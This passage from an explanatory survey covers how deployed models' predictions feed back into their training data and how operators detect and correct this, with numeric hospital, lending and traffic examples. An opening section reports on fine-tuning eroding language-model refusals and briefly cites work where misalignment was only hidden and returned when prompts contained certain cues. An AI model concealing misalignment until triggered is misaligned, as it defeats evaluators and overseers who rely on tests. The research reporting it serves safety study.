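| Distance penalty on internal activations | 18.8% | 34.0% | 39.5% | – |

Mixing in selected conversations had almost no effect on performance on these tasks, though it required about 5% more training and scoring the candidate conversations once. The penalty on predictions protected nearly as well, but it stopped the model from learning the swapped symbols at all, because every correct answer differed from the original model's predictions. It did no such harm in Faroese, so how much it interferes with learning depends on how far the new task departs from what the model already does. Penalizing distance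 between internal activations did not help, at least at the strength tested.

A low rate of misalignment on a standard test may also be misleading. Domingues and colleagues cite work by Dubiński and colleagues in which some interventions only hid the misalignment, which returned when a prompt contained certain cues.

A third approach limits which weights, or which directions in weight space, can change. *SafeTune* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) compared several such methods. Llama-3.1-8B refused 80.3% of harmful requests before fine-tuning and 51.9% after training on legal data. With SafeGrad, which removes the part of each update that conflicts with safety, it refused 93.6%, and its accuracy on law questions was 10.1 percentage points higher than after plain fine-tuning. But each result comes from a single run, and the refusal score doesn't measure whether the model also began refusing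 harmless requests. Seven other training constraints barely improved on plain fine-tuning. *RefusalGuard* (2026), which protects the internal structure behind refusals, also reports better safety with competitive maths scores.

Blocking the directions that matter for safety at the start of training may not be enough to preserve safety. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues that the curvature of the task loss can bend later updates back towards those directions. Under its assumptions, the safety loss grows with the fourth power of training time, so doubling the training time would multiply the loss by 16. This growth rate cannot describe a whole training run like those of Vishnubhotla and colleagues, because safety later recovered in those runs.

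Testing a fine-tuned model before release does not change its training, so it can affect performance on the new task only if the model fails and the operator has to repair it or give up the improvement. Khan, Winecoff and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning*, examined 100 models, including widely used medical and legal ones, and found that fine-tuned models often improved on some safety tests while getting worse on others. A developer's tests of the original model are therefore a poor substitute for testing the fine-tuned one.

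The choice of test also affects how much safety appears to be lost. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a credit-decision assistant on 1,035 loan decisions, which raised its decision-quality score from 0.34 to 0.52. Its refusal rate on general safety tests fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%. On prompts that invited unfair lending, refusals fell from 8.3% to zero, and the share of answers that used protected traits such as sex or religion as justification rose from 67% to 96%. Repairing the model after training raised decision quality further, to 0.62, and restored the original refusal rate on these prompts, but 83% of answers still cited protected traits. All the fair-lending percentages are multiples of 1/24, so the test may have had only 24 prompts, and the fall in refusals from 8.3% to zero may represent only two prompts.

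## How can an operator detect the problem, and what works better than plain refitting?

An operator can test a fine-tuned model's refusals before release, because any reduction in safety is already in the weights. But people respond to a new policy only after it is deployed, so the operator has to monitor the loss for a rise while the policy is in use.

### Keeping the old version running

The most direct check is to keep using the old version on a random share of new cases and compare the two versions' losses. Both run during the same recession or flu season, so the difference in loss comes from the update and chance.

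A smaller harm takes more cases to detect. In the hospital example, refitting raised the deployed loss from 0.170 to 0.239. If each version directed care for a random half of the patients, about 235 patients per version would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Comparing deaths directly would take only about 135 per version, but the refit would cause about 19 extra deaths by the end of the test. In the first coin example, refitting from the optimal policy raised the loss by only 0.0027, so the lender would need about 146,000 applicants per version to detect the increase.

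The comparison also assumes that each person responds only to the version applied to them. Suppose a company publishes a house-price forecast, and the price index ends up at 1.2 times the average forecast minus 0.2. If every buyer saw a forecast of 1.10, the index would be 1.12, an error of 0.020. If every buyer saw a forecast of 1.12, the index would be 1.144, an error of 0.024. But if half the buyers saw each forecast, the index would be 1.132, and the second forecast would look better, with an error of 0.012 against 0.032, even though it does worse when every buyer sees it. The company would have to randomize whole cities instead of buyers. A short test can also mislead, since applicants may take months to learn what raises a new credit score, and loans take years to be repaid or default.

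An operator with no comparison group can still monitor the loss. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) gives sequential tests for deciding, as true outcomes arrive, whether a model does significantly worse in use than on its training data. Such a test could catch the hospital's refit, which had a loss of 0.125 on the data used to fit it. It would not flag the messaging app, whose loss fell every round because the badly served users were leaving. An alarm also doesn't show whether the policy caused the change.

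### Testing for policy-induced shift

To find the cause, the operator has to vary the predictions deliberately. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test that temporarily replaces the model's predictions with imposed ones. The test divides the range of one feature into bands, gives neighbouring bands opposite predictions, and swaps them after a fixed number of cases. If predictions influence the data, the mix of cases should change differently depending on whether the imposed prediction was correct. Most shifts with outside causes should not follow the swaps.

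Simulated feedback on a public loan dataset made a type of case more common each time it received a particular prediction. The test detected this feedback almost every time unless it was extremely weak. It failed on credit-card fraud data, where only 0.172% of cases were fraudulent. Across all the experiments, it raised false alarms in up to 20% of runs without feedback, although each statistical test used a 1% significance level. A gradual outside shift could also produce a wrong result by moving a cluster of cases from one band to the next within a trial.

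Standard drift detectors did worse at this task. One that monitors the features detected most model-driven feedback but could not distinguish it from outside shift. Another, which monitors the error rate, missed the feedback in every scenario because the feedback loop was making the model more accurate.

The checkerboard test works best before a feedback loop has settled. Detection fell noticeably even when a model that induced its own feedback handled only a quarter of the cases, because the data soon stopped changing. The test also requires the operator to misclassify some people on purpose. Gower-Winter and colleagues say a new method is needed where this would be unethical or infeasible. They had no real dataset with known feedback on which to try the checkerboard test.

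### Estimating the feedback from two refits

Hardt shows how to measure the feedback strength from refits the operator has made anyway. In his model, each exact refit equals a fixed part s plus μ times the policy in use:

θₜ₊₁ = s + μθₜ.

Subtracting this equation from the next round's removes s, so

μ = (θₜ₊₂ − θₜ₊₁)/(θₜ₊₁ − θₜ).

For the traffic app's forecasts of 1.10, 0.88 and 1.144, this ratio is −1.2, as before. The fixed part is 0.88 + 1.2 × 1.10 = 2.2, and the stable forecast is 2.2/(1 + 1.2) = 1, which the app can deploy without further retraining. If feedback differs between kinds of cases, the operator can repeat the calculation for each kind.

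Sampling error limits the method. If a single count has a variance of 1 and the app fits each forecast to 10,000 counts, the estimate of μ has a standard error of about 0.06. With 100 counts, the standard error is about 0.6, which makes the estimate nearly useless. The error also grows as the changes between refits shrink, so an operator can learn little about the feedback from a loop that has almost settled.

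Outside drift distorts the estimate more, because s no longer cancels. Suppose a holiday takes 300 cars an hour off the road before the second refit, so s falls from 2.2 to 1.9. The second refit is then 0.844 instead of 1.144, and the changes are −0.22 and −0.036. The estimate of μ becomes +0.16, so a strongly self-negating forecast looks slightly self-fulfilling. More data would not help, because with three policies the operator cannot separate a change in s from the effect of the forecast.

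If people respond only to the predictions made about them, the operator can avoid this by varying the policy within a single period. The lender to traders could forecast 1 for one random group and 1.5 for another. The groups' profits would average 1.5 and 1.75, so μ = 0.25/0.5 = 0.5. A market boom would raise both averages and leave the difference unchanged.

### Penalizing large changes

An operator who doesn't know μ can still make retraining more cautious. One way is to add a penalty of ½λ(φ − θₜ)² to the refit, where θₜ is the policy in use. If the loss is half the squared error, the new policy is a weighted average of the plain refit and the old policy, and each round multiplies the distance from the stable policy by

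(μ + λ)/(1 + λ).

For the traffic app, a penalty weight of λ = 1 changes the factor from −1.2 to −0.1. Starting from 1.10, the next forecasts are 0.99 and 1.001, quickly approaching 1. The penalty doesn't move the stable policy, because it is zero when the policy stops changing. But if stable policies have a high deployed loss, this method still leads to one.

When self-fulfilling feedback is above 1, the penalty slows the policy's drift but cannot stop it. With μ = 1.2, the factor is 1.1 at λ = 1 and 1.02 at λ = 9, but it never falls to 1. The penalty also slows the response to outside shift. With no feedback and λ = 1, each refit closes only half the gap to the new best policy.

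The penalty can also remove the error floor that comes from refitting on small samples. Kabra and Patel prove that retraining converges to the stable policy, even with the same limited number of records each round, if μ is below 1, the policy shifts only the average outcome, and the penalty's weight grows by 1 each round. The growing weight averages out the sampling errors. Convergence is extremely slow under strong self-fulfilling feedback. At μ = 0.9, the influence of the starting policy after t rounds shrinks roughly as t^(−0.1), so cutting it to a tenth takes on the order of ten billion rounds. After many rounds, the policy can also barely move, even if the world changes.

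### Shrinking predictions towards zero

A penalty on the size of the predictions can tame feedback above 1. Hardt adds δ times the squared prediction to the squared error, which divides every refit by 1 + δ:

θₜ₊₁ = (s + μθₜ)/(1 + δ).

Retraining now converges whenever |μ| is below 1 + δ. Hardt calls s the stable signal, the part of the outcome that doesn't depend on the policy.

Suppose a platform predicts how many minutes above average a video's watch time will be. A good video gets 1 extra minute from its quality, plus 1.2 times the predicted extra minutes, because the platform promotes videos with high predictions. The platform starts with a very wrong prediction of −6.

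| Refits | Plain refitting | With shrinkage, δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6.00 | −6.00 |
| 1 | −6.20 | −3.10 |
| 2 | −6.44 | −1.36 |
| 3 | −6.73 | −0.32 |
| 4 | −7.07 | 0.31 |
| Limit | No limit | 1.25 |

Plain refitting ranks the good video lower and lower, while shrinkage soon ranks it above average. The stable policy without shrinkage would be no better for the video. It predicts −5, and the video then gets 1 − 6 = −5, so the prediction is exactly right even though the policy ranks videos in the opposite order of their quality.

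Shrinkage makes retraining settle on a prediction that doesn't match the outcome. At a prediction of 1.25, the video gets 2.5 extra minutes, twice what the platform predicts. This may not matter for a platform that only needs a ranking, but it would for a traffic app. With δ = 1, the traffic forecast would settle at 688 cars an hour while 1,375 arrived, and its excess deployed loss would be nearly ten times that of the original 1,100-car forecast. The penalty on changes is the better choice for self-negating feedback.

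Hardt proves that if δ is large enough, shrunken retraining converges to a multiple of the stable signal, however weak that signal is compared with the feedback. In his example, clicks depend 90% on display ranking and 10% on quality, and retraining still ends up ranking by quality. This ranking is guaranteed only if the feedback is equally strong for every item. Suppose one video has a quality of 1 and a feedback strength of 0.2, and another has a quality of 0.6 and a feedback strength of 1.2. With δ = 1, their predictions settle at 0.56 and 0.75, so the lower-quality video ranks first.

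If only the ranking matters, the platform could instead rescale its predictions to a fixed overall size after each refit. Hardt proves that this recovers the quality ranking however strong the self-fulfilling feedback is, unless the platform starts from the exact reverse of the stable signal. In the 90% example, the bound on the remaining misalignment shrinks by a tenth each round.

### A penalty that reaches the optimal policy

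Shrinkage moves the end point of retraining, and sometimes the move is an improvement. In the example of the lender to traders, a profit is (1 + 0.25θ)z₀ + 1 + 0.5θ, plain retraining ends at a forecast of 2, and the optimal forecast is 0.8. Kabra and Patel derive the weight λ on a penalty of ½λφ² that makes retraining end at the optimal policy:

λ = σ(μ₀σ + (1 − μ)σ₀)/(μ₀(1 − μ) − σ₀σ).

For the traders this is 0.1875/0.25 = 0.75. Each refit then sets the forecast to (1 + 0.5θ)/1.75. Starting from 0, the forecast moves to 0.57, 0.73 and 0.78, and the deployed loss falls from 1.000 towards 0.900.

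The formula needs all four constants, including those that describe how the policy changes the average and spread of outcomes. Kabra and Patel say the method is impractical without good estimates of them. In this example, a bad guess does little harm. A weight of 0.2 gives a loss of 0.962 and a weight of 2 gives 0.925, compared with 1.125 for plain retraining.

That tolerance depends on the optimal forecast being smaller than the stable one. In the first coin example, the optimal policy exaggerates the difference between applicants, so it lies farther from zero than the stable policy, and any penalty on size would push retraining in the wrong direction. An operator therefore has to know something about the feedback to decide whether to shrink the policy or enlarge it.

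### Minimizing the deployed loss directly

An operator who can estimate the feedback can use it to choose the policy, instead of adjusting a penalty. Lin and Zrnic (2023), in *Plug-in Performative Optimization*, set out three steps:

1. Deploy a varied set of policies and record the data each one produces.
2. Choose a simple family of distribution maps and fit it to those records.
3. Use the fitted map to calculate which policy would have the lowest deployed loss.

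The third step needs only computation, since the fitted map predicts the data for policies the operator has never deployed.

The simple family is usually wrong, but it can still be useful. In one of their examples, a policy forecasts that an event has chance θ, and the actual chance is 0.5 + μθ + ηθ². The operator assumes a straight line, 0.5 + bθ, and fits b to data from forecasts spread evenly between 0 and 1. With plenty of data, b approaches μ + 0.75η, and the calculated policy is (1 − b)/(2 − 4b). For μ = 0.1 and η = 0.3, b is 0.325.

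| Policy | Forecast θ | Deployed loss |
|---|---|---|
| Stable, from retraining | 0.736 | 0.194 |
| Calculated from the straight-line model | 0.964 | 0.117 |
| Optimal | 1.000 | 0.100 |

The wrong model closes about four-fifths of the gap. Lin and Zrnic prove that the calculated policy's deployed loss exceeds the optimum by at most twice the sum of two errors: the error from using the wrong model family, which remains however much data is collected, and the error from limited data, which typically shrinks as 1/√n for n observations. This guarantee can be weak in practice. If 5% of people respond in ways the family cannot describe and the loss lies between 0 and 1, the bound allows an excess of 0.2 even with unlimited data, which is more than the stable policy's total loss in the table.

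Methods that assume no particular form of feedback avoid the first error but learn much more slowly. Lin and Zrnic cite one whose error is about n^(−1/(d+1)) after n observations, for a policy with d parameters. With nine parameters, halving the error takes about 1,000 times as many observations, compared with four times as many for the fitted map. Zhao notes that this method also has to explore the entire range of policies, which is often infeasible.

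A more modest approach is to explore only near the current policy. Suppose the lender to traders has settled at the stable forecast of 2. Refitting returns 2, so comparing the new version with the old one reveals nothing. If the lender tries 1.9 and 2.1, it finds deployed losses of 1.089 and 1.164. The slope is 0.075/0.2 = 0.375, so the lender should lower its forecast. This slope includes the policy's effect on the data, the same kind of effect that the steering correction for reward models is meant to calculate.

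Lee and Zrnic extend this method to settings where outside shift moves the optimal policy. If the deployed loss is convex in every round, they bound the total excess loss over T rounds by a multiple of d√T(1 + V), where V is the total distance the optimal policy moves. If the optimal policy moves by a fixed amount every round, V grows in proportion to T and the bound becomes uninformative. A convex loss function gives a convex deployed loss when the policy affects little of the data, as when most of the shift comes from outside, but strong feedback can destroy that convexity.

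The choice of loss matters more with these methods than with plain refitting, because they are designed to use the policy's influence to lower the loss. In the forecasting example, the optimal policy forecasts a 100% chance of the event, which makes the event happen 90% of the time.

### Randomizing among several policies

In the earlier school example, no single prediction was stable, because predictions below 60% triggered help that raised the graduation rate from 55% to 75%. Farina and Perdomo show that a random mixture of policies can still be stable, meaning that no single policy would have a lower loss on the data the mixture produces.

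For the school, the mixture predicts just under 60% a quarter of the time, which triggers help, and exactly 60% the rest of the time, which does not. The overall graduation rate is then 0.25 × 75% + 0.75 × 55% = 60%. Every prediction matches that average, so the school has no reason to refit. A school that refitted to its whole history each round would approach this mixture on its own, because its prediction would hover around 60%.

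| Policy | Students who get help | Graduation rate | Deployed loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating refits, on average | 50% | 65% | 0.258 |
| Stable mixture | 25% | 60% | 0.240 |
| Always just under 60% | 100% | 75% | 0.210 |

The mixture stops the cycle and has a lower loss than alternating refits, but it helps only half as many students. Always predicting just under 60% would lower the loss further, and far more students would graduate. A stable policy therefore doesn't guarantee a low loss or a good result for the people affected. Farina and Perdomo note that the stable mixture is also optimal in some problems, including the simpler cutoff example in which the outcome is always 0 or 1, but not in general.

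Their guarantee holds however strongly or abruptly people respond. It covers any learning method with "no regret", meaning one whose average loss over time is almost as low as that of the best single policy in hindsight on the same data. Choosing at random among all the policies such a method has deployed gives a mixture that is stable up to an error equal to the average regret per round.

Reaching an error of 0.001 this way takes on the order of 1,000 deployments when the loss is strongly convex and a million when it is only convex, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Farina and Perdomo later reduced this to about d log(1/error), where d is the number of policy parameters, or roughly 70 deployments for a policy with ten parameters. Each deployment gives the slope of the loss on that policy's own data, which lets their method discard a large part of the remaining range of policies.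 A final calculation then assigns the mixture's weights. They also prove that for small errors no method can do much better in the worst case.

Seventy deployments is reasonable for an online platform that can release a few dozen models a year, but would take seventy years for a lender that refits annually. The deployments must happen in sequence because each policy depends on what the previous one revealed. The method also requires a convex loss. Farina and Perdomo construct a non-convex loss for which every mixture is far from stable, so the guarantee doesn't extend to neural networks in general.

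A mixture also treats identical people differently. At the school, a random draw decides which quarter of the students get help that would raise a student's chance of graduating by 20 percentage points. An administrator could defend a lottery if the school could help only a quarter of them, but a lottery is much harder to defend when its only purpose is to keep the predictions consistent with the records.

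### Held-out groups and exploration

An operator can collect data that the policy hasn't influenced by making some decisions without it. For example, a hospital could hide its risk score from doctors for a random 10% of patients. These patients' records show how people fare without the score, so a model refit to those records won't assign low risk to patients who did well only because a high score prompted treatment.

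The harm from holding out patients depends on what they lose. In the hospital example, suppose they get no treatment from the emergency team. Among the 200 patients each month, the held-out group would include ten with internal bleeding, whose death rate would be 40% instead of 10%. Even if the team used the spare places for frail patients, about 2.8 more people would die each month than under the first version of the model. That is better than plain refitting, which averages 14 extra deaths a month, but a hospital that already knows the treatment works has no good reason to withhold it. Hiding the score is easier to justify, especially while nobody knows whether it helps, because doctors can still call the team.

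Held-out groups don't help when the policy indirectly affects the people in them. A driver who doesn't use a navigation app still encounters the traffic it redirects. Loan applicants who don't know whether the lender will use their score have the same reason to game it as other applicants do.

Exploration, which means approving some rejected applicants at random, fills the gap in a lender's records. For the lender that wrongly stopped lending to type B applicants, correcting the mistake this way costs nothing, because each exploratory loan would earn 0.2 on average. Type B applicants repay 80% of the time, and lending breaks even at 75%. If they repaid only 60% of the time, each loan would lose 0.6 on average.

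The lender cannot know in advance which case it faces, and it learns slowly from a small amount of exploration. It needs about 256 loans to distinguish 80% from 75% by two standard errors. If it has 40 type B applicants a year and approves a random tenth of them, collecting that many loans would take 64 years. Exploration works much faster when the lender is large or the mistake it needs to detect is large.

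Random approvals can hurt borrowers as well as the lender. Most of the Spanish lender's randomly approved borrowers fell behind on payments, and a default can damage someone's credit for years. A lender can reduce the harm by making only small loans to applicants just below its cutoff, but it then learns nothing about people far below the cutoff.

### Predicting what would happen without intervention

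Part of the hospital's trouble comes from predicting recorded deaths, which depend on whom the team treats. Mishler and Dalmasso argue that models meant to guide decisions should instead predict a counterfactual outcome, such as whether the patient would die without the treatment. In the example, that risk is 40% for bleeding patients and 20% for frail ones, regardless of whom the team treats. A correct model of that risk stays correct after deployment, so they say the policy's own effects no longer create a need to retrain.

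To estimate the untreated risk, the hospital needs comparable patients who went untreated, and it must record everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome. If doctors treat patients who look pale and nobody writes that down, the untreated patients will be healthier than their records suggest. Once the team treats every bleeding patient, the hospital has no recent untreated patients to compare and has to rely on old records or a held-out group. The argument also fails if the policy changes more than decisions, for example if patients exaggerate their symptoms to get a higher score.

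The patients with the highest untreated risk are not always the ones treatment helps most. Suppose the frail patients' death rate were 50% without treatment and 48% with it. A team that treated the patients with the highest untreated risk would choose the frail patients, and 88 of the 200 patients would die each month. If the team treated the bleeding patients instead, 60 would die, because treatment lowers their risk by 30 percentage points rather than 2. To see which group benefits more, the hospital needs to predict patients' outcomes both with and without treatment and compare them.

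Counterfactual risks can still change for outside reasons, such as a new drug or an ageing population. The hospital then has to refit using recent patients whose outcomes show the untreated risk, but a successful policy leaves few such patients.
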